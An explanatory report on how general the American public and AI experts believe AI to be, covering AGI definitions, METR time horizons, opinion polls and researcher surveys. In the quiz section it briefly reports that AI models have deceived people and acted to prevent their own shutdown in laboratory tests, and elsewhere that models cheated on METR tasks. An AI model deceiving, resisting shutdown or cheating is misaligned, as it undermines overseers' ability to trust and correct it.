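# How general do the public and experts think AI is, and how do their beliefs shape AI safety politics?

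## What does it mean to say that an AI system is general?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that people need thought to do, such as translating a letter or reading an X-ray. An AI system's generality is the range of different tasks it can do well. For most of the field's history, each system did one job. A chess program, for example, could only play chess. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text. A single model can draft a letter, write software and solve equations, which makes it far more general than a chess program.

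People disagree about how wide the range is now and how wide it will soon become. This matters for politics because a government that expects machines to take over most office work within ten years has reason to write different laws from one that regards chatbots as better search engines. Researchers have studied these beliefs mostly in the United States, so their findings may not hold elsewhere.

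### Range, skill, reliability and independence

An AI model might prove a theorem that mathematicians had worked on for decades, then wrongly answer that if one shirt dries on the line in an hour, five shirts hung side by side will take five hours. We can't give a good answer to whether such a model is general without first separating four properties that people treat as one in everyday conversation.

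Range is how many kinds of task a model does well, and skill is how well it does any one task. The imaginary prover is better at proving the theorem than any living mathematician, but it is worse at laundry than a ten-year-old, so laundry falls outside its range. A chess engine has enormous skill at chess and almost no range.

Reliability is how often the model succeeds when people repeatedly give it the same kind of task. The prover might get the shirts right seven times in ten, and it might have needed forty attempts to find its proof. The failed attempts do little harm, because a mathematician can check the proofs and discard the bad ones. But someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose gets one answer and may act on it. Autonomy is a separate property, the ability to work unsupervised. If a mathematician chose the theorem, suggested the approach and steered the model out of dead ends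 for three weeks, the proof is just as good, but the model has shown much less independence.

Real systems have milder versions of the same profile. They perform well on some tasks but fail at others that people find easier, a pattern researchers call uneven or "jagged" capability. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult math problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. On software engineering, however, it trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 points to 167 on an index from the research group Epoch AI, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

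Gaps much larger than three points exist within a single workplace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps with software tools) help its own researchers, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the main figures. Agents handled 79% of the checks on training runs and finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but they failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the stage at which a trained model answers users. Standards outside the AI companies can be even higher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own office work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

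### AGI, high-level machine intelligence and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Surveys of AI researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess engine does not qualify because it is superhuman at only one task.

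Pollsters rarely use these short versions unchanged. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which draws on this survey, gives two definitions of AGI, one in the main text and another in a footnote. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018. Its report on that survey, *High-level machine intelligence*, has much milder wording than the researchers' surveys. In a 2017 pilot, GovAI had asked about "human-level AI" instead.

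| Wording | Tasks | Skill | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, main text (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | On the market, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| AGI, footnote (Forecasting Research Institute) | The vast majority of non-physical work tasks | Better than top human performance | A commercial system |
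| High-level machine intelligence (GovAI) | Almost all economically relevant tasks | Better than the median human at each | None |
| Human-level AI, pilot (GovAI) | "Tasks" and "decisions", with no list | As good as the average human | None |

Suppose engineers fix the prover's trouble with shirts and keep improving it until it outperforms the best human on nineteen of every twenty non-physical work tasks. The remaining tasks include most of what a psychotherapist does. This commercial system is AGI under the footnote, because nineteen in twenty is a vast majority, but not under the main text, which requires it to excel in every occupation, including psychotherapy. A cheap system that performs at the 95th percentile in every occupation but never outperforms the best human meets the main text's definition but not the footnote's. Two people who agree on every fact about a system can therefore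 disagree about whether it is AGI. None of the definitions in the table specifies how much human supervision the system may have. Some researchers have proposed graded scales instead of a yes-or-no threshold.

### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its metric, the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a given success rate. Length is the number of hours the task takes a skilled person.

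According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first hires professionals and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. They work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have about five years' experience on average. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that is less sensitive to one very slow worker. For some tasks it lacks reliable timings and uses estimates instead.

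Next the AI attempts each task, six times over. METR sets its successes against the human times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. One can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the predicted chance that the AI succeeds, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. T is the 50% time horizon, since p is exactly one half when t equals T. Say that T is ten hours and b is 1. The curve then gives the AI a 91% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a forty-hour task, and it crosses 80% at two and a half hours, which is the 80% time horizon. The same model has a horizon of ten hours or of two and a half, depending on the success rate one asks for, and a headline that leaves the rate out is close to useless.

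*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new figure is less certain than earlier ones because the human times behind it are mostly estimates. In May 2026, METR put the task length for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes at the 80% threshold, already within the range that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had predicted for the end of the year.

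The working week here describes how hard a task is, not how long the model can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire, and someone who already knew it would need less time. Much of the 50% success rate reflects which tasks the model can do, and only some of it is luck from one attempt to the next. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR reports, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

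The fitted curve also depends on the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for the AI as they take people longer. The imaginary prover violates this completely, since it solves a problem that takes people many years and fails one that takes ten seconds. Real AIs depart from the assumption less. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model therefore moves from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor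 of 2.3 either way. The estimates can also depend heavily on how cheating is counted. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR endorsed neither number. The trend looks much more reliable than any one model's score.

Another dispute is how far the scores carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that, at 80% success, estimates in the style of METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived those estimates from Epoch's index, not from METR's own measurements, and also discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff give an AI may be impossible, which would lower the real-work figures.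 Still, METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work, and its update is consistent with that. METR had models design new tests of AI systems and score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful and that the models scored the arguments less well than people did. But Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year ago every model was clearly below it.

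### Beliefs, attitudes and errors

A capability belief is a belief about what AI can do now or will do by some date. An attitude is a judgement that AI is good, bad, worrying or welcome. The two can vary separately, since someone can think an AI system is impressive and still want it banned. GovAI's survey measured both. The median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 54%, while 31% of the sample supported developing it, 27% opposed it and 29% took neither side. Respondents with a computer science or engineering degree thought it somewhat less likely by 2028 than others did (48% against 55% on average), but people with computing experience, an overlapping group, were more in favour of developing it.

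Writers on AI use three standards to judge whether a belief about AI capabilities is wrong. The most convenient is expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute uses it in its AGI question, where the event to forecast is more than half of its panel agreeing that AGI exists. But experts disagree among themselves and change their minds, and when they differ from the public, the difference alone doesn't show which side is mistaken.

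Test results are direct evidence about an AI system. They can refute the claim that no AI does advanced mathematics, for instance, but they are much less useful for judging claims about amounts. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that scores rank models without measuring the distance between them, so a higher score is evidence that one model is better but doesn't show how many times better it is. Tests also favour work that is easy to mark.

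Forecasts can be checked against later events, but this takes time. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours near the top of the likely range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March, METR's estimate for the newest Claude model had risen from about 5 hours to about 12, and the forecast already looked much too low. The November figure of a working week, about 40 hours, was for a different set of tasks.

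An overestimate is a belief that an AI system is more capable than tests and later events show, and an underestimate is a belief that it is less capable. Disagreeing with experts does not by itself make a belief either one. Someone who watches the prover finish its theorem and then trusts it with any household question overestimates its range and reliability. Someone who sees only the shirt example and concludes that the system cannot reason underestimates its skill. Both rely on real evidence, but on different parts of it.

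Such errors can lead policymakers to put the wrong risk first, meaning one that was less pressing than another on the evidence available at the time. Suppose a government sees the theorem and spends its whole AI safety budget on the danger of autonomous machine scientists, while its health ministry receives more and more reports of bad answers to simple dosage questions. The government has chosen the wrong risk if those reports, together with what it then knew about machine scientists, made the dosage errors the more pressing problem. How pressing a harm is depends on its severity as well as its likelihood, so an improbable catastrophe can properly come before a common nuisance. Because severity matters too, two people with the same beliefs about what AI can do may still rank the harms differently.

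Most evidence about what people believe AI can do comes from polls, and a poll's method affects its results. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random, for example from a list of home addresses, so everyone has a known chance of selection and the margin of error has a clear meaning. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, usually online. Pollsters then weight the answers to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education, but weighting cannot remove a difference they did not measure, such as an unusual interest in technology. Question wording also matters. In GovAI's main survey, the median chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years was 54%, while in its pilot the median for "human-level AI" over the same span was 44%. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because the pilot used different respondents, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website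 where people sign up for small paid jobs. Results also depend on how a poll handles "don't know" answers. In GovAI's question on support for high-level machine intelligence, 12% chose that option, and excluding them raises support from 31% to 35%. If the questionnaire doesn't offer the option, some of these people will guess, and pollsters cannot distinguish their guesses from beliefs.

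## How general does the public think today's AI is?

Pollsters rarely ask how wide a range of tasks AI can do. They usually ask whether AI has reached some named level, such as AGI, or whether it does a particular job better than people, and the two kinds of question give very different impressions of what the public thinks. All the polls here are American, and people elsewhere may see AI differently.

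### Polls on AGI in 2023

In April 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, seven in ten American adults agreed that existing AI tools could achieve AGI, according to Morning Consult's online survey of 2,203 adults (*Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*). Among people who used AI every week, 83% agreed, and about two in three thought existing tools could achieve sentience, the ability to perceive and feel things.

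The seven-in-ten result is much less impressive given how the question was worded. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) first told respondents that "some technology companies have claimed their AI platforms have shown signs of" AGI, and that Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and other prominent people wanted a pause in AI development. It then asked whether existing tools were capable of achieving AGI, and 21% answered "yes, definitely", 49% "yes, probably", 19% "no, probably not" and 11% "no, definitely not". The poll offered no "don't know" option, although 40% of respondents had heard little or nothing about AGI before it defined the term as a machine's ability to do any task that a human can. Two-thirds had not used an AI application in the past month.

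"Capable of achieving" is also ambiguous. People could answer yes because they thought ChatGPT was already AGI or because they thought it might become AGI after ten more years of work. In the same set of questions, 61% said that existing tools could achieve the "singularity", which Morning Consult defined as the point where AGI exceeds human intelligence. That answer makes more sense as a guess about what the tools would become than as a description of the chatbots of 2023.

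The research company Public First asked more directly when human-level AI would arrive, and let people answer that it already had. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reports the company's online poll of 2,052 US adults, which ran from 8 to 19 March. In the summary, 28% believed that human-level AI already existed, but in the body of the report the figure is 21%. The 28% may leave out people who answered "don't know". Dupont and colleagues leave out people with no opinion when they report a question about human extinction, and the two versions of that result differ in the same way. They don't explain the gap, so 21% is the safer figure to quote.

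Even the 21% figure is hard to reconcile with the same respondents' answers about particular tasks. Only 54% thought that AI could play chess at a human level, about 25 years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Fewer believed it could match people at recognising handwriting (40%), writing computer programs (38%), making up a funny new joke (27%), or providing therapy or counselling (15%). So at least 6% of the sample believed that human-level AI existed without believing that AI could provide counselling as well as a person.

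Many of them probably used a lower standard. Dupont and colleagues also asked what would make an AI a person's equal in intelligence, and the most popular answer, at 47%, was the ability to hold a conversation, which ChatGPT already had. People who used this standard could call ChatGPT human-level without overestimating any single ability. The poll doesn't separate them from people who meant that it could do whatever a person can, who were clearly wrong.

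### AI against people, task by task

Comparisons between AI and people are easier to interpret if the pollster names a task. YouGov, a polling company that questions a panel of volunteers, asked 1,110 US adult citizens on 16–20 July 2026 whether AI can currently think better or worse than various people. 33% rated AI above the average person, 29% below, and 25% saw no difference. The margin of error is about four points, so the gap between the first two groups may be due to sampling error.

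The answers changed surprisingly little when YouGov compared AI with cleverer adults. AI led the average college professor by one point (30% to 29%) and the average computer programmer by two. It had a large lead only over children, at 27 points over the average high school student, 40 over an elementary school student and 45 over a toddler. Many respondents probably have no firm idea of how well AI thinks, and "about as well as an adult" is a natural guess. It's also possible, though less likely, that Americans don't believe professors think better than anyone else.

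Comparing AI with named people or political parties is a worse way to measure what the public thinks of AI, because the answers mostly reflect opinions of those people and parties. When asked about Donald Trump, 52% of respondents said AI thinks better than he does and 19% said it thinks worse. For the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the figures were 23% and 27%. Democrats and Republicans were each much more likely to rate AI above members of the other party than above members of their own.

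When YouGov asked how AI compares with humans, respondents' answers depended on the kind of question. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44% rated AI better than humans and 18% worse. On complex reasoning the split was 33% to 28%, and on creativity it was 25% to 37%. Another YouGov poll from the same summer, run with *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June, seems to conflict with the reasoning result. Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*, reports that 43% of the 1,604 adult citizens polled, the largest group, said that AI cannot reason better than humans. Both results can be right, because someone who thinks that AI and people reason equally well would reject "better" without choosing "worse".

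YouGov's most detailed list of tasks is from a year earlier. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov polled 1,122 adult citizens on 8–11 August 2025. They compared AI with people who do each task professionally, rating AI both as it was then and as they expected it to be a decade later. The table combines the "much" and "somewhat" answers.

| Task | AI better now | About equal now | AI worse now | Not sure | AI better in a decade |
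|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 12% | 57% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 20% | 44% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 17% | 34% |
| Creating visual art | 20% | 24% | 42% | 14% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% | 17% | 32% |
| Writing news articles | 17% | 21% | 46% | 14% | 27% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 14% | 23% |
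| Providing customer service | 15% | 22% | 50% | 12% | 25% |
| Writing TV scripts | 14% | 19% | 48% | 18% | 19% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% | 17% | 16% |

This public does not think AI is general. Of the ten tasks, people gave AI a clear lead only on translation and rated it roughly even with professionals on software. They favored professionals on the other eight, most by more than 20 points. On six of the ten, more people expected AI to still be worse than professionals in 2035 than expected it to be better. The public sees AI's abilities as uneven, as they are in real systems, but whether it is right about where AI is strong or weak depends on the task.

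Answers about software are the easiest to check. At the time of the poll, the best-known new model was GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was a little over two hours. A professional's projects run for weeks, so the 27% who rated AI worse had the better case if they were thinking of the whole job. "Equal" or "better" was defensible for someone thinking of short, well-defined programs. Time horizons are now about a working week, so "worse" is much harder to defend than it was in August 2025, at least for work that a computer can mark.

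Gallup and Bentley University's annual survey of Americans asked about some of the same tasks in 2023 and 2026. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the public rated AI below people on every task in both surveys. The share who said "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, but nearly all of that decline went to "about as well" rather than "better". Views on AI's hiring recommendations hardly changed. The share who rated AI above people rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%.

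These changes are small for three years in which AI improved greatly. Americans now think slightly better of AI's abilities, but over the past year their view of its effects has worsened. The share who believe that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

Gallup's and YouGov's recent figures are not comparable with the seven in ten that Morning Consult found in 2023, so they don't show that belief in AI's generality has collapsed. Morning Consult asked what AI tools were capable of achieving, while Gallup and YouGov asked what AI does better than people. Only Gallup has repeated its question, and its figures have risen slightly.

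People have also become less confident that they can tell AI-made videos from real ones. In August 2025, 42% told YouGov that they could always or usually tell a video of a real person from one made by AI, and 4% said they never could. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 adult citizens on 1–5 April, 35% said they always or usually could and 10% said they never could. These answers reflect people's confidence in their own judgment as well as their beliefs about AI's skill, but the change is in the direction one would expect if people had noticed the videos getting better.

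Trust in AI is also related to beliefs about its capability. YouGov's *AI* (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens, between 31 March and 2 April, how much they trust AI to do various things. For providing accurate information, 47% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount and 45% had little or no trust. The split was 38% to 52% for creating original ideas and 23% to 64% for making ethical decisions. As in the July results, facts ranked highest and creativity lower. But someone may think that AI could work out the ethical answer and still not want it to decide, so the ethics result partly reflects attitudes rather than beliefs about capability.

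People use AI for a wider range of tasks than their ratings of it suggest. In the March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51% of Americans said they had used AI tools to research a topic they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. The share who had analysed data with them rose from 17% to 27%, and the share who had created images from 16% to 24%. One in five had used them for medical advice, a task on which Gallup's respondents rate AI below people. People may use a chatbot even if they consider it second best, because it is cheap and available at any hour.

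### What people have in mind when they hear "AI"

Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults on 17–23 February 2026 to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that comes to mind. Pew draws its panel at random, so its figures are more reliable than those from volunteers. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots were the most common answer, at 29% in the detailed results (Pew Research Center, 2026). Robots and science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, came next with 8%, then images and videos with 7% and generative AI and large language models with 6%. Search engines had 3%, and virtual assistants, social media, and news and information had 2% each.

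Only about 35% of Americans think first of chatbots or language models, the kind of system that has made AI more general, when they think of AI. People who picture a film robot, a search engine or a fake photograph are rating something else when a pollster asks whether AI thinks better than a professor. In Pew's survey, 96% had heard at least a little about AI and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. But about half of adults didn't use chatbots, and their idea of AI may come mainly from headlines or films.

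### A quiz on what AI can already do

None of these polls measures whether people's answers are correct. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, tried to do so in a survey of 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, asked respondents whether AI can already do each of 16 actions, will be able to in two to three years, four to nine years, or ten or more years, or never will. Respondents could also answer "not sure". The firm marked some of the actions as things AI could already do and counted each person's correct answers. Respondents with twelve or more correct answers formed the high-knowledge group (24% of the sample), those with eight to eleven formed the moderate group (61%), and those with seven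 or fewer formed the low group (15%).

Many respondents knew that AI can recommend films and products and translate correctly, and that it cannot feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that AI can deceive people, and fewer still knew that it can take action to prevent its own shutdown. The answer key was right, because models had by then done both in laboratory tests, but researchers built those tests to provoke the behaviour, and they differ greatly from everyday use. "Deceive" is also ambiguous. A chatbot that writes a convincing lie on request has deceived someone in one sense, but a respondent who thinks deception requires intention could reasonably deny that a machine can do it.

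The total score doesn't show whether people overestimate or underestimate AI. Someone who thinks AI can run a company and someone who thinks it cannot deceive anybody each lose one point. The cut-offs are also somewhat arbitrary, since a single answer separates the top of the moderate group from the bottom of the high one. High scorers used AI about as often as adults overall, so practice alone doesn't explain their scores. They were also more likely to be college graduates and to want strict regulation.

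An answer key like this one goes out of date as AI improves. AI rarely loses abilities, so the answers on translation, recommendations, deception and shutdown should stay correct. Progress on benchmarks won't settle the question about emotions, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything. The answer on running a successful company still seems correct, but further progress could overturn it. Running a company takes months or years of loosely defined work, and the best models still fall short of an employee even on Epoch AI's office tasks. People who answered "within two to three years" in 2025 have until the autumn of 2028 to be proved right.

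The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports that 49% of respondents expected "expert-level AI" within two years. The survey had described it as autonomous systems that match skilled experts at research, medicine, law, software, university teaching and more. In YouGov's poll two months earlier, only 55% expected AI to equal or beat professionals at medical diagnosis within ten years. Diagnosis is just one item in FLI's description, so a system that meets the whole description should take longer to build. FLI's respondents had just read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, which may have made it seem close. As in 2023, people more readily believed in a named level of AI than in the tasks it consists of.

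### Too much credit and too little

Some of the public's errors come from misunderstanding how chatbots work. The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults in August 2025 and released the data. The education scholar Punya Mishra's blog post analysing it, *How do people think AI works?* (2026), reports that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. But when asked what a chatbot does when it replies, 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose the intended answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought that a human in the background writes each one.

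Thinking of a chatbot as a database makes AI seem more reliable and much less general than it is. People expect database entries to be right, so someone with this picture has a reason to trust a chatbot's facts too much. The same person has a reason to doubt that it could write a new program or prove a new theorem, since nobody has stored the answer. In total, 66% of the sample chose either a database or a script, neither of which could produce anything new.

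It is unclear how many of them draw those conclusions. The four answers add up to 100%, so people who had no idea were probably guessing. Many chatbots also now search the web before they reply, which makes "looking up" partly true, although the model still writes the reply and can misreport what it finds. The survey's question on "hallucination", the term for a chatbot making things up, is better evidence that people overrate reliability. Only 51% knew what it meant. Some of the others may have seen chatbots invent facts without knowing the word, but 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed the system.

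So the public overestimates AI in some ways and underestimates it in others. It underestimated AI at chess in 2023, and at deception and resisting shutdown in 2025. People overestimate AI when they take a chatbot's reply for a stored fact, and those who said in 2023 that human-level AI existed also overestimated it if they meant AI that could do everything a person can. The 28% who told YouGov in July 2026 that AI is worse than people at complex reasoning were wrong about mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, but closer to right about open-ended office work.

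Experience with AI doesn't seem to correct these errors. Frequent users rated AI's abilities higher than other people did in Morning Consult's 2023 poll and YouGov's 2026 poll. But in the Searchlight data, 27% of regular users knew how a chatbot produces its replies, compared with 28% of everyone, and 49% of users understood hallucination, compared with 52% of non-users. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

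A much larger survey shows the same pattern. The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by researchers at Rutgers University, asked 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports an average score of 48%. Random guessing would average 50% if "accurate" and "inaccurate" were the only possible answers. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said that they understand the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report, concluded that use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". Because the survey compares different people at one moment, it is also possible that confident people are more likely to start using AI.

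## What do experts believe, and how far do they agree?

Experts' forecasts for human-level AI differ by decades, partly because the word "expert" covers people who know different things. University researchers know how the models work. Staff at AI companies also see new systems before the public does, but their employers gain if people expect rapid progress. Economists study how fast firms adopt technology, policy analysts study governments, and safety specialists study how AI might cause a catastrophe. Most of these experts have no special skill at forecasting.

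Company leaders tend to give the earliest dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, note that some of them expect AGI within one to four years. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that company leaders expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while a panel of experts forecasts slower progress, and quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that marketing motivates some of the grandest claims. Company leaders do have a marketing motive, but their forecasts have been fairly accurate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while other AI experts expected slower progress than occurred. What the leaders promised within six months tended to arrive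 in six to eighteen.

Foreign policy experts agree on much less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026) reports that they disagreed on almost everything about AI in 2035. Nearly all thought that governments are failing to keep pace, but they could agree on that without agreeing on how capable AI will be.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

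*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023. The team emailed about 18,500 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and 2,778 (15%) replied. They offered each person $50 and said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be more likely to answer. Industry researchers were still under-represented.

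Unlike the polls of the American public, this sample is international, and researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than the others did. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when it might arrive, so the sample wasn't full of campaigners, but many of the forecasts were probably quick guesses.

Grace and colleagues asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, which they defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what firms would adopt. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, before ChatGPT's release, the 50% date was 2060.

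The 2047 figure isn't quite what most people would take it to be. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. They then averaged the curves:

P(t) = (1/N) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)]

N is the number of researchers, F₁(t) is the first researcher's probability that the milestone arrives by year t, and the headline date is the year when P(t) reaches one half. If half the researchers gave 90% by 2047 and the other half gave 10%, the average would be 50%, although no researcher gave that probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement, so the same answers can produce different headline dates.

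### Why two similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues asked other respondents, chosen at random, when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. This gap makes little sense, because jobs consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job too.

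The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds, so it isn't the result of one unusual sample. Sarma and colleagues, in a report drafted by language models under human direction, attribute the later date to a requirement that firms deploy the technology. That is a mistake, since respondents were told in both questions to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they mention two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. The second difference seems more likely to matter, because someone who has just thought of such a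 job will probably base the date for all occupations on it, while "every task" doesn't bring any particular task to mind.

The dates for single occupations fit this explanation. The survey's chart shows surgeons and AI researchers becoming fully automatable after 2047, the year by which machines are forecast to have an even chance of doing everything better than people.

Even answers to the same question varied with its format. Respondents asked for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90% gave a combined 50% date of 2040, 17 years away. Those asked for the chance within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years, gave a combined 50% date of 2057, 34 years away.

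As a cross-check, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had moved towards human-level performance during their career. At that pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, around 2042. This is much closer to the answer about tasks than to the answer about occupations, although one area reaching human level requires less than machines doing everything. The survey supports "probably within a few decades" as the researchers' view in 2023, but not a particular year.

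### How the researchers' forecasts have fared

Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 narrower tasks. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, so a task can be feasible before anyone has demonstrated it. Respondents gave 33 of the 39 at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

Two of the forecasts with the earliest dates look about right. Respondents gave an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a website with payment processing from scratch, and an even chance that it could improve an existing language model by further training, both without human help. Either job would usually take a skilled developer days, and the best models now finish about half of METR's week-long tasks.

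The forecasts for mathematics were badly wrong. Respondents expected AI to routinely prove publishable theorems and solve a long-standing open problem around 2050, about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. Researchers had been even more pessimistic in the first round, in 2016. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, they gave 2066 for publishable theorems and 2051 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for university students.

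AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, held a newer round in December 2024. Its paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the results as "sooner than we thought". But Todd reports that the median date for AI to solve a long-unsolved problem in mathematics was still about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The survey's wording requires AI to work without further human input, and how much guidance a model had is debatable for any single proof. But with hundreds of proofs, it's hard to defend a date in the 2050s.

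Individual experts did little better. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Researchers have also misjudged what AI could already do. In a comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a reader noted that respondents in 2022 put several milestones about five years away, although ChatGPT reached them within months. AI had clearly reached at least one of them before the respondents answered. This is understandable, because someone who works on computer vision needn't follow speech or translation closely. A typical respondent was informed about most of the survey's 39 tasks but didn't specialize in them.

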